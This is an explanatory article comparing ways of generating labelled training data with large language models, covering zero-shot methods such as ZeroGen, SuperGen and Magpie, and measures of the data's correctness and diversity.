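# Generating training data with large language models: zero-shot, feedback-based, attribute-based and reference-based methods compared

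## How a language model can write a labelled dataset

Synthetic training data are examples that one program produces to train another, in place of examples that people collect from the world. Since the early 2020s, the producing program has often been a large language model, a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text and continues or answers the text a user gives it (the prompt). In the simplest case, someone prompts the model for a thousand film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, then trains a much smaller model on them to tell the two kinds apart. The large model is the *generator* and the small one is the *student*. Many papers call the generator the "teacher" or "PLM" (pre-trained language model), and some call the student the "TAM" (tiny task model).

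Researchers developed most of the methods on classification tasks of this kind, where answers are easy to check, but now use them to produce other kinds of data too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can start from a few human-written instructions and write thousands more, with answers, for training other models to follow instructions. It also describes generated test questions, which developers want because published tests leak into the text that new models learn from. Generated text has also entered the general corpora on which large models first train; *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives Nemotron-CC as an example. A model can also generate its own training data, as in the systems that Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) survey in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*.

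### Two directions of one task

In a classification task, each input x gets a label y from a short fixed list. Here, x is the text of a review and y is "positive" or "negative". A classifier takes the text and returns a label, so it should return "positive" for "A deep and meaningful film".

One can make training data by running the task backwards, which is called *task inversion*. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) defines the student's task as predicting the label y from the text x, and the generator's task as producing x given y. For example, *ZEROGEN* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an early method, uses the prompt "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", which contains the label. The generator writes the review, and one stores it with that label. Repeating this many thousands of times, with a label chosen each time, produces the dataset.

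In an inverted dataset, the label is fixed first, and the generator then writes a review to match it instead of judging an existing one. A label is wrong when the generator writes a review that doesn't match it. Fixing the labels first also lets the user decide how often each one occurs, whereas real collections rarely have the proportions a user wants.

Inversion helps most when writing a text to fit a label is easier than labelling a text. *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which a model must read a passage and list every fact in it as a triplet of subject, relation and object, using only entries from the Wikidata knowledge base. The GPT-3.5 models of the time could not do this because they lacked the catalogue of permitted entries. They could do the reverse and write a short text expressing a handful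 of given triplets and no other facts. Josifoski and colleagues made 1.8 million training examples this way and had people check a sample. In REBEL, the largest existing dataset for the task, only 29% of the facts in the texts appeared in the accompanying lists. The figure was 57% for the method used to make the new training set and 85% for a second GPT-3.5 model. The new training set also covers rare relations better. Its rarest relation occurs 65 times, whereas half of REBEL's relations occur 34 times or fewer. Models trained on the new data beat the previous best model of their size by a very wide margin, although the margin was widest on a test set written by GPT-3.5.

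### Neighbouring techniques

People often confuse dataset generation with three other ways of using a large model.

One can ask the large model for the answer each time a review comes in. This approach uses no dataset or student model, but every new review requires another call to the large model.

The large model can also label real, unlabelled reviews, so that a student learns from real text with machine labels. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) put the price of labels from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, at less than a tenth of the human price on average. Some authors, including Long, Wang and colleagues in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (2024), count labelling as a special case of data generation. The difference matters in practice because only labelling requires a supply of real texts.

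In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) compared these options using a later version of GPT-3. Their tasks included SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, and FewRel, where the classifier must identify which of 64 relations (such as "head of government") holds between two names in a sentence. The student was BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

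| Method | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 cost (US$) | FewRel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model answers every test item | 95.77 | 7.33 | 25.85 |
| Student trained on real texts with GPT-3 labels | 87.75 | 11.31 | 0.18 at best |
| Student trained on texts GPT-3 wrote | 73.81 | 0.91 | 44.11 |
| Student trained on real texts with human labels | 88.47 | 221–300 | 84.95 |

On film reviews, generation comes last by a wide margin. The labelled reviews were real and came from the same collection as the test reviews, which probably explains much of the 14-point gap between labelling and generating. On FewRel, the order is reversed. GPT-3 labelled sentences poorly when one prompt had to explain all 64 relations, and the students trained on its labels did about as well as a program that gives every sentence the same relation. GPT-3 could write a sentence for one named relation at a time, and with five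 real examples of each relation, generation reached 67.71.

Two things weaken the FewRel comparison. Ding and colleagues matched the methods by cost, so they compared 384 labelled examples with 12,800 generated ones, and for the direct answers they used ChatGPT instead of the more expensive GPT-3. Current models also accept far longer prompts, so a long list of labels is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. Even so, a generator still has to deal with only one label at a time, however many there are.

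The remaining neighbour is *knowledge distillation*, in which a student imitates a larger model's output probabilities. In the classical version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the large model reads an existing input and returns a probability for every label. It computes these from raw scores z, one per label, as

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

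where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T flattens the probabilities, so that small differences among the unlikely labels become visible. The student trains to reproduce the whole set. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a much greater chance of that than of passing for a carrot, and the student learns this too. On handwritten digits a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also matched the large network's probabilities. The large network made 67.

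Unlike standard distillation, dataset generation needs no existing inputs, and the student sees only one label per text, without probabilities to show that a lukewarm review was a close call. The two methods are still related. Van Duijn and colleagues show that if a student can see only the text a larger language model emits, and not its probabilities, the distillation objective reduces to ordinary training on that text. This is the only kind of distillation possible with commercial models whose probabilities are private. It is also the older kind, as *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation for language models, traces the technique to 2006 work that trained students on synthetic data.

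### Why generate data

The most common reason to train a student model on generated data, rather than use the large model directly, is the cost of running the large model. Ye and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that 90% of the infrastructure cost of machine learning in production comes from running models. In Ding and colleagues' figures, GPT-3 cost about 0.4 cents per review when it answered directly, so the 91 cents spent on generating 3,000 examples would have labelled roughly 230 reviews. Anyone with more reviews than that saves money by training a student, provided the student costs almost nothing to run. However, the student was 22 points less accurate, which often matters, and much of the work on better generation methods aims to recover that accuracy.

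Ding and colleagues estimate that labelling 3,000 SST-2 sentences by hand would take about 1,000 minutes, compared with four minutes to generate the same number of examples. For some tasks, there are no texts to annotate, or too few from the rare classes. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) gives control as another reason to generate data, since a user can request more of whatever a collection lacks.

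Privacy is a weaker reason to generate data than it seems. Hospitals cannot share patients' notes freely, and generated notes seem to solve the problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* overstates the case when it says that synthetic data keep the statistical properties of real data and contain no personally identifiable information. Guo and Chen (2024), in *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that researchers have extracted specific items of training data from large models, so generated text may repeat them, and that sending private documents to a company's model is itself a disclosure. The risk depends on the method. A generator that works from label names alone can leak only what was in its own training data, whereas one that rewrites real patient notes can also leak details from those notes.

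### The general form and the four families

Long and colleagues write the whole business as one line, which in words is:

generated data = generator(task description, supporting data)

The supporting data are optional. Once the pairs have been generated, the student model is trained on them, usually by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a high probability to each text's stored label. It is then tested on *gold data*, which are real examples whose labels come from people or occur naturally, such as the star rating a reviewer left.

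Long and colleagues use "supporting data" to mean a few labelled examples or some unlabelled texts. If we extend the term to any information beyond the task description and the label names, we can sort the methods into four families by the supporting data they use.

| Family | What it adds to the task description | With film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | Label names only | "Positive", "negative" |
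| Feedback | A signal from a student trained on the generated data | Which generated reviews helped the student, or which kinds it still gets wrong |
| Attribute control | Lists of properties to vary | Genre, length, whether the review dwells on plot or acting |
| Reference data | Real documents or datasets | Plot summaries to write about, real reviews to rewrite |

These categories overlap. A method can both vary attributes and use feedback. *Few-shot generation*, which Ding and colleagues used, puts a few real reviews into the prompt as examples to follow, so it uses a small amount of reference data. A method can also use feedback to discard or down-weight existing examples, without changing the prompt.

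The families also differ in how much effort their added information takes to obtain. Label names require no extra work. Feedback requires extra rounds of training, and a person or a model has to write the attribute lists. Reference-based methods need real documents, and a lack of those may be the reason for generating data in the first place. Any comparison has to track what information each family uses, because one family may be more accurate due to information the others didn't have.

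### What makes a generated dataset good

Four qualities come up throughout the literature, under various names.

- *Correctness* is the share of generated examples whose text fits the assigned label and the task.
- *Diversity* is how much the examples differ from one another in wording, content and meaning.
- *Resemblance* is how close the generated texts, taken together, come to real ones.
- *Utility* is how well a student trained on the data performs on gold test data.

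Researchers have not settled on terms for data quality. Long and colleagues use faithfulness and diversity. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, use validity, fidelity, diversity and utility, and their "fidelity" covers parts of both correctness and resemblance. They also separate intrinsic evaluation, which examines the data directly, from extrinsic evaluation, which trains a model on the data and tests it. Utility as defined here is extrinsic, as are most published evaluations. Zhang and colleagues think intrinsic evaluation is underdeveloped.

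Two invented datasets of four reviews each show why no single quality will do.

| Dataset | Text | Stored label | Label fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A wonderful film with great acting. | positive | yes |
| A | A wonderful film with superb acting. | positive | yes |
| A | A terrible film with poor acting. | negative | yes |
| A | A terrible film with awful acting. | negative | yes |
| B | I looked at my watch four times before the first car chase. | positive | no |
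| B | Shot in eleven days on a phone, and I would happily sit through it again tonight. | positive | yes |
| B | My grandmother can't stand westerns and has now seen this one twice. | negative | no |
| B | Two good jokes, both in the trailer. | negative | yes |

Dataset A's labels are all correct, but a student model could fit it perfectly by learning that "wonderful" goes with one label and "terrible" with the other. It would then have no basis for classifying a real review that mentions looking at a watch. Ten thousand more sentences on the same pattern would hardly help. Dataset B is more varied and reads more like what people write, but half its labels are wrong. Random guessing between two labels would do as well, so the labels carry no information about the texts.

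Generated data can be varied and correctly labelled without resembling real data. For example, if a generator writes all its reviews in the style of a newspaper critic, a student model trained on them could still do badly on one-line comments from a website.

Real generated datasets lie somewhere between A and B, and the user can partly control where. A generator picks each word from a range of likely ones, and the user can widen or narrow that range. Ye and colleagues found that the settings that produced more varied text also produced more texts that did not fit their labels.

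## Zero-shot generation from a task description

In zero-shot generation, the generator receives only a description of the task and the names of the labels, without labelled examples, unlabelled texts or a list of topics. Anything the prompt doesn't specify, such as which film a review discusses or how long the review is, depends on what the generator learned in training. The other three families of methods add to this procedure, mostly to fix its weaknesses.

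ZeroGen is the standard version. Ye and colleagues tested it in 2022 with generators that are tiny by today's standards, so its scores are outdated, but it is still the clearest description of the method.

### ZeroGen step by step

For a task with k labels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a label y at random, giving each label the same probability, 1/k.
2. Insert the label into a fixed prompt T(y). For a positive film review, this is "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark.
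3. Sample a text x from P(x | T(y)), the generator's probability distribution over continuations of the prompt, and stop when the generator closes the quotation mark.
4. Store the pair (x, y), unless the text is very short, very long or never reaches a closing quotation mark.
5. Repeat until the dataset is large enough.
6. Train the student on 90% of the pairs, and use the other 10% to choose between versions of the student.

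Step 3 has to be random because every positive review starts from the same prompt, and a generator that always picked the most likely next word would write the same review each time. By default, ZeroGen draws each word from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to 90%.

Step 6 reserves gold data for the final test, so the validation examples share the faults of the training examples. Suppose the generator writes lukewarm reviews when the prompt asks for negative ones. A student that learns to label lukewarm reviews as negative will then do well in validation, and the problem will go unnoticed until the student is run on real reviews.

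Tasks whose input has two texts need an extra stage. In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the student reads a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. ZeroGen first obtains a passage c, then puts c and the label y into the prompt and samples the question from P(x | T(c, y)). SQuAD has no fixed list of labels, so a standard program finds the names, dates and similar items in the passage, and ZeroGen picks one at random as the answer, which serves as the label. For a passage about the accuracy of Bible translations, the chosen answer was "Jehovah". The generator wrote "Who is the one and only true God?", which fits the answer but has little to do with the passage.

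For tasks where the student judges how two sentences relate, c is the first sentence and the generator writes the second. ZeroGen could generate c too, but Ye and colleagues took it from a corpus of real text, so their sentence-pair experiments used a little reference data.

The same idea works for film reviews: the generator first invents a film title, then writes a positive or negative review of that film. On IMDb, a collection of long reviews, this raised the student's accuracy modestly, from 81.84% to 83.40%, which Ye and colleagues attribute to more varied reviews. On the single sentences of SST-2, the gain was only 0.11 points. A plainer prompt without titles, "Task: Write a review for a good movie", also reached 83.40% on IMDb but did much worse than the title prompt on SST-2.

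### The main experiment

The generators were three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 117 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each generated 200,000 examples for each of six datasets, which took about 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor. The students were DistilBERT, a small pre-trained model with 66 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older type of network, with about 7 million parameters and no pre-training.

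The table gives the results for DistilBERT with the largest generator, GPT2-XL. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. AdversarialQA is similar to SQuAD but harder. For SQuAD and AdversarialQA, the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the human answer.

| Dataset | GPT2-XL answers directly | Student, generated data | Student, gold data |
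|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 80.64 | 84.28 | 87.24 |
| SST-2 | 89.22 | 87.27 | 89.68 |
| QNLI | 60.60 | 71.19 | 88.05 |
| RTE | 57.04 | 59.93 | 58.12 |
| SQuAD | 4.61 | 25.50 | 76.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 2.13 | 6.33 | 18.60 |

Across the three generators and six datasets, DistilBERT trained on generated data beat direct prompting of the generator in 15 of 18 comparisons. On film reviews, it came within three points of DistilBERT trained on gold data, but on SQuAD it was 51 points behind.

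The student's higher score on RTE is weak evidence that generated data can beat gold data, because RTE has only about 2,500 gold training examples and all three scores are within ten points of chance. The LSTM's result on SST-2 is somewhat better evidence, since it scored 78.40% with generated data and 76.30% with a much smaller gold set.

These figures are also closer to a best case than to what a user should expect, because Ye and colleagues wrote several prompts for each task and reported the best result. On QNLI, the students' accuracy ranged from 53.71% to 70.55% depending on the prompt, and a user without gold data could not tell which prompt was best.

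### Close relatives

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, had already generated a complete dataset for a task in which the student scores how similar two sentences are. Their method, DINO, asks GPT2-XL for two sentences that "mean the same thing", "are somewhat similar" or "are on completely different topics". It supplies the first sentence and lets the generator write the second. The trouble is that a sentence written for one label often fits another label too. DINO therefore compares each candidate word's probability under the wanted instruction, p, with its highest probability under the competing instructions, p′. If p is lower, it multiplies the word's probability by

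α = exp(λ(p − p′))

with λ set to 100. A word with probability 0.02 under the wanted instruction and 0.05 under a competing one gets a factor of exp(−3), or about 0.05, so it almost disappears.

Without this penalty, the correlation between the student's scores and human scores on one group of test sets fell from 76.09 to 65.50 (out of 100). Averaged over all the test sets, DINO's student reached 75.20, slightly above the 74.21 of the same student trained on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs from a related task. DINO's training data was very noisy, however. When Schick and Schütze checked 100 pairs by hand, only 47% of those intended to have the same meaning did. For example, the generator paired "A man is playing the cello" with "The cello is playing the man".

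*Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes unsupervised data generation, which is often grouped with these methods although it puts up to 32 real unlabelled texts into each prompt. On IMDb, the student scored 96.29% with 32 texts per prompt, 91.34% with one and 64.21% with none. The last score is far below ZeroGen's with GPT2-XL, perhaps because the prompt was designed around examples.

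SuperGen appeared at almost the same time as ZeroGen. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, generate many more texts than they need and keep those with the highest average log-probability per word,

r = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

on the assumption that a text the generator finds likely after "negative" is probably negative. Together with some noise-robust training, this gave an average of 69.4 on seven language-understanding tasks. Direct prompting gave 50.1, the best method using 32 gold examples per label gave 67.3, and full gold training sets gave 84.9. Picking texts at random instead of by probability lowered SuperGen's average to 65.1.

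Meng and colleagues also trained a student model on their generated data after it had trained on gold examples. The generated data improved the student's performance when it had 32 to 64 gold examples per class, made no difference at 128, and reduced performance at 256. So zero-shot data of this quality were about as useful as roughly a hundred gold examples per class, which many users could write in a day or two.

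### Why a student can beat its generator

A small model can learn a task from a large one and then do it better. The usual explanation is that models like GPT-2 were better at writing reviews than at classifying them. Wang and colleagues point out that the star rating usually comes before the review on web pages, so a model's training data contains many examples of a review following a rating and few of the reverse. Direct classification also requires a rule for turning the model's next word into a label, and any such rule loses some information.

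SuperGen generates training data with a model called CTRL, which classified SST-2 sentences with 72.5% accuracy when used directly. A student model trained on CTRL's labels for the real training sentences reached 73.6%, so training a student added very little by itself. A student trained on sentences that CTRL wrote reached 92.8%.

The student's design can help too. A question-answering student only has to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage, whereas GPT2-XL could reply with any words, which probably explains much of why it scored only 4.61% on SQuAD. Ye and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL on its own generated data. Its IMDb accuracy rose from 80.64% to 90.71%, so direct prompting had understated its ability to classify sentiment. On SQuAD it reached 25.78%, almost exactly what DistilBERT got from the same data with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Both models got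 about 76% when trained on gold data, so the generated data, not the student, limited performance on SQuAD.

This advantage was mostly limited to the models of that period. Later models had extra training in answering questions, and in Ding and colleagues' comparison, the large model already scored well above its student on SST-2.

### Dataset size, wording and larger generators

Generating 10,000 examples was enough to beat direct prompting on most of the six datasets. Accuracy kept rising with more examples, but by less and less, because every new text comes from the same distribution. If one review in a thousand focuses on the soundtrack, 10,000 reviews will contain about ten of them and 200,000 about two hundred, but a kind of review that the generator never writes will still be missing. More examples also do not reduce the share of wrong labels. Some prompts yielded too few distinct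 texts. For example, GPT2-XL could not produce 100,000 with "Positive Movie Review:".

Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. Shortening "The movie review in positive sentiment is" to "The positive movie review is" lowered the student's score by 4 points on IMDb and 9 on SST-2. The same change lowered the score of direct prompting by 13 and 17 points, respectively. Training on many samples from one prompt seems to reduce the effect of poor wording.

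A larger generator did not always help. Ye and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT2-XL. The student's SQuAD score rose from 25.50% to 33.27%, but its accuracy fell from 84.28% to 79.99% on IMDb and from 71.19% to 52.97% on QNLI. Ye and colleagues attribute the drops to reusing the prompts that had worked best for GPT2-XL. This is plausible, since OPT's direct answers on IMDb were also 17 points less accurate than GPT2-XL's, but they did not test the explanation by looking for prompts that suited OPT.

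### Harder tasks

Film reviews suit zero-shot generation unusually well because each label's name almost defines it, the web has many examples, and each text has to meet only one condition.

A SQuAD question must fit the passage and have exactly the chosen answer. According to a model trained on gold data, 83% of ZeroGen's IMDb reviews matched their labels, but only 13% of its SQuAD questions matched their answers. Some labels also require text that generators have learned to avoid. One of SuperGen's tasks needs ungrammatical sentences, which Meng and colleagues could generate only by making the sampling almost random. Their student model scored 32.7 out of 100 on that task, compared with 62.6 when trained on gold data.

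Newer generators still struggle with such tasks. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) replaced human training sets with data from four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (from the Llama, Olmo, Qwen and Gemma families). Their standard prompt contained a few real examples, so the generators probably had more help than strict zero-shot generation allows.

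| Task | Student, generated data | Student, gold data |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, five grades of sentiment | 38.3–43.0 | 58.1 |
| Emotions in Twitter posts, several at once | 26.4–40.8 | 59.0 |
| Part of speech of every word | 71.9–82.2 | 93.0 |
| Grammatical structure of a sentence | 8.5–24.9 | 93.2 |

The last task has the most conditions because the generator must write a sentence and correctly link every word in it to another. Two of the four models could not even follow the required format.

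The first two tasks are also hard because their labels are partly a matter of opinion. A prompt that gives only the label names "negative" and "very negative" doesn't specify where a particular group of annotators separated the two. The generator can write typical examples of each, but the student needs borderline ones. The generated examples for both tasks were mostly easier to learn than the human ones, and for emotions even a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model produced no examples in the hardest region.

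It is unclear how much of the gap comes from subjectivity. Part-of-speech tagging is far less subjective, yet the students still lost more than 10 points on it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that subjectivity matters. In that study, 25 people rated each of a large set of model answers to open-ended requests, and language models' ratings matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed with one another. The experiment tested judging texts, but a generator that applies a single standard for "angry" would presumably have the same difficulty when writing them.

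### What the generator has already seen

"Zero-shot" describes what the user supplies, but the generator may have been trained on much more. IMDb, SST-2 and SQuAD were all public before GPT-2 existed, and later models could be trained on years of web pages that discuss or copy them.

Some of this exposure is harmless. A generator that has read many reviews with star ratings has learned what reviews look like, and the method is meant to use that knowledge. SuperGen relies on the exposure more directly. It prompts CTRL for a positive review with "Rating: 5.0", a code that CTRL's training had included as a guide to what kind of text follows. When Meng and colleagues switched to GPT-2, which had no such codes, the student's SST-2 accuracy fell from 92.8% to 88.2%. The worst case would be a generator that had memorised the test texts with their labels and reproduced them as training data, because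 the student's score would then partly measure copying.

None of these experiments measures how often that happens, but there are hints that generators stay close to their training data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 open models with uninformative openings such as "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects heavy use of exam data in training. Llama models sometimes began repeating the addresses of personal social media accounts.

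The cleanest test would use a dataset collected after the generator's training ended. Until someone runs it, scores on well-known public datasets probably overstate how well the method would work on a task such as sorting a company's customer complaints into categories that don't appear on the web.

### Prompting with almost nothing

Some newer methods drop even the task description. Chat models learn from conversations in which fixed markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Since the model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user request. This request was then submitted in the ordinary way and the answer stored. The method requires control over the model's raw input, which in practice means using a model with downloadable weights.

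Magpie generates requests and answers for training chat models, at a cost of $0.12 to $1.10 per thousand examples. It doesn't let the user choose a label, so it cannot replace ZeroGen for classification. Xu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on 300,000 filtered examples, then used a GPT-4 model to compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate, adjusted for length, was 25.1%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own chat version of the model, 14.6% after training on a larger set of real user conversations, and 7.2% with Self-Instruct, which starts from human-written seed requests.

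The student did less well in mathematics, solving 47.9% of a set of school problems, against 71.7% for Meta's version. More than half the generated requests asked for information, and few involved reasoning. Adding 150,000 examples on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%. Xu and colleagues generated these examples by telling the model that it was a chatbot for a particular subject, which amounts to putting a task description back in the prompt.

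Kwon and Zou's experiment shows why a task description is necessary: what a model writes without one depends heavily on the model. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, while the Llama models leaned towards literature and psychology. The topics a model favours are a poor measure of its ability, since GPT-OSS models almost never wrote about law unprompted but do not seem to be worse at it.

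Later work keeps Magpie's method but adds safeguards or source material. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) reports using about 163 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of such data to train a code model, and recommends sampling settings that favour variety. *In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) reports that many generated requests were too simple, lacked focus, contradicted themselves or contained their own answers, and uses a strict filter to remove them. *LongMagpie* (2025) adds documents to the process to obtain requests about long texts, and *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) does the same with pictures, so neither method is zero-shot.

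### Narrow outputs from current models

GPT-2 was a *base model*, trained only to continue text. Most current generators are *instruction-tuned*, or trained further to follow requests. *BARE* (2025) compares the two as data generators and finds that base models generally produce more diverse data, but of lower quality. Rerunning ZeroGen with an instruction-tuned model should therefore produce fewer wrong labels than Ye and colleagues had, but more repetition.

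Researchers disagree about how repetitive model-generated text is. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". If that is typical, generating data with several models will add less variety than one would hope.

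Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request are bound to look alike on this scale. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the narrowness, but nobody has collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

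Counting ideas avoids the problem with the scale, and both sides agree that the answers are concentrated by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Word counts also show repetition. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Human poets often use "light" too, so the stronger evidence is that one GPT-OSS model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

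None of these studies trained a student, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. It probably depends on whether the repeated words appear more often with one label than another, as "wonderful" did in the invented dataset A.

The models can still produce rarer ideas. Besides the rivers, Schaeffer and colleagues found pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers among the answers to the original prompt, though many came from models that had listed several metaphors in one answer. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, without any additional training.

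## Measuring correctness, diversity and resemblance to real text

Correctness, diversity and resemblance to real text are easier to measure than utility because they don't require training a student model. Van Duijn and colleagues note that they are only proxies for utility. Each also has several definitions, and the same datasets can rank differently depending on which one is used.

### Correctness

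Every version of correctness compares the stored label with the verdict of some checker f:

correctness = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of examples, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The versions differ in what checks the labels.

Ye and colleagues measured correctness with a RoBERTa-Large classifier trained on gold data. It agreed with the human label on 92.42% of real IMDb reviews, so a flawless generated dataset should score about 92%. A score well above that means the generated texts are easier to classify than real ones. The classifier also has to pick one of the labels it was trained on, so a favourable restaurant review passes as a correct "positive" film review. People who generate data because they have no gold data can't train such a classifier.

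Human judges can check the topic as well as the label. But they are slow and disagree about subjective labels, and small samples leave a wide margin of error. If 80 of 100 checked texts are correct, the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower.

A language model can also judge the generated answers. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used two models to score answers from 1 to 5 against written criteria. This works for open-ended answers, which have no label to compare them with. However, the judge may make the same errors as the generator and approve the examples that mislead the student model. Zhang and colleagues also warn that each language model's scores have their own biases.

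Running generated code on tests gives its pass rate, the fraction of tests it passes. A program that passes them all may still fail on inputs they don't cover, and the risk is greater when a model wrote both the program and the tests, as in OpenCodeInstruct, a coding dataset in Zhang and colleagues' survey. For mathematics, the equivalent is to keep only solutions that reach the known answer, though some of those solutions use faulty reasoning.

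### Diversity

The simplest measures of diversity count words. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-n does the same for sequences of n words. Both fall as a dataset grows, because common words keep recurring, so they are only suitable for comparing datasets of the same size.

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the texts repeat one another's phrases. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a text with a set of reference texts. If pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, then

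BLEU-4 = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

apart from a penalty for texts shorter than their references. For Self-BLEU, one scores each generated text with all the others as references, and averages the results. Lower values mean more diversity.

Dataset A, the invented example from the first section, is small enough that we can compute its Self-BLEU by hand. Its first review is "A wonderful film with great acting." Of the six words, only "great" is missing from the other three reviews, so p₁ is 5/6. Three of the five two-word sequences also occur in those reviews, as do two of the four three-word sequences and one of the three four-word sequences. Multiplying 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3 gives 1/12, and the fourth root of that is 0.54. The other three reviews have the same structure and the same score, so the dataset's Self-BLEU is also 0.54. In dataset B, no two reviews share a two-word sequence, so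 its Self-BLEU is 0.

More references give more chances of a match, so Self-BLEU also depends on the number of texts. Ye and colleagues always compared each of 1,000 sampled texts with the other 999. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), a study of generated shopping queries, reports both distinct-2 and Self-BLEU-4 but treats Self-BLEU as more reliable when the set of texts is fixed. It also found that the same instruction about syntax made queries from Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 much more diverse but those from Qwen3 more repetitive.

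Near-duplicate rates often rely on *ROUGE-L*, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The two positive reviews in dataset A share five words in order, which gives a score of 10/12, or 0.83. A positive and a negative review share four, which gives 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, every review in A has a near-duplicate, and removing the duplicates would leave one review per label. A threshold of 0.6 would leave only one review in total, so a near-duplicate rate means little without its threshold. Lago and colleagues filtered their data with a related overlap score and a threshold of 0.4, and often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they kept.

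*Entity entropy* looks only at names. A program finds the people, places and works that the texts mention, and one computes

H = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

where p(e) is the share of all mentions that go to the name e. If a hundred mentions all refer to one film, H is 0. If they refer to a hundred different films, it is 6.6. This is a good test for a generator that keeps returning to a few famous titles, but invented names count as much as real ones, and two texts can be identical apart from the name.

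All of these measures treat "The plot drags" and "The story is slow" as almost unrelated. Embeddings can show that they mean much the same. The most common embedding measure is the average similarity over all pairs of M texts,

average similarity = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all i < j

where hᵢ is the embedding of text i, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Many papers report 1 minus this figure as a distance.

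An average hides how the texts are arranged. The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), uses the whole table of similarities. Let K be the n-by-n matrix whose entries are the similarities between texts, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are n numbers that add up to 1 and show how the collection's variation is spread over independent directions. The score is

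Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all texts are the same, to n, when the n texts have nothing in common, so one can read it as the effective number of different texts. For dataset A, we can compute it by hand if we define similarity as the share of words that two reviews have in common. This similarity is 5/6 for reviews with the same label and 4/6 for the others. The eigenvalues of K/4 are then 0.792, 0.125, 0.042 and 0.042, which give a score of 2.03, so the four reviews are about as diverse as two reviews with nothing in common.

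A related score is the logarithm of K's determinant, the product of K's eigenvalues. It is so sensitive to repetition that a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, so in practice one has to add a small constant to K's diagonal.

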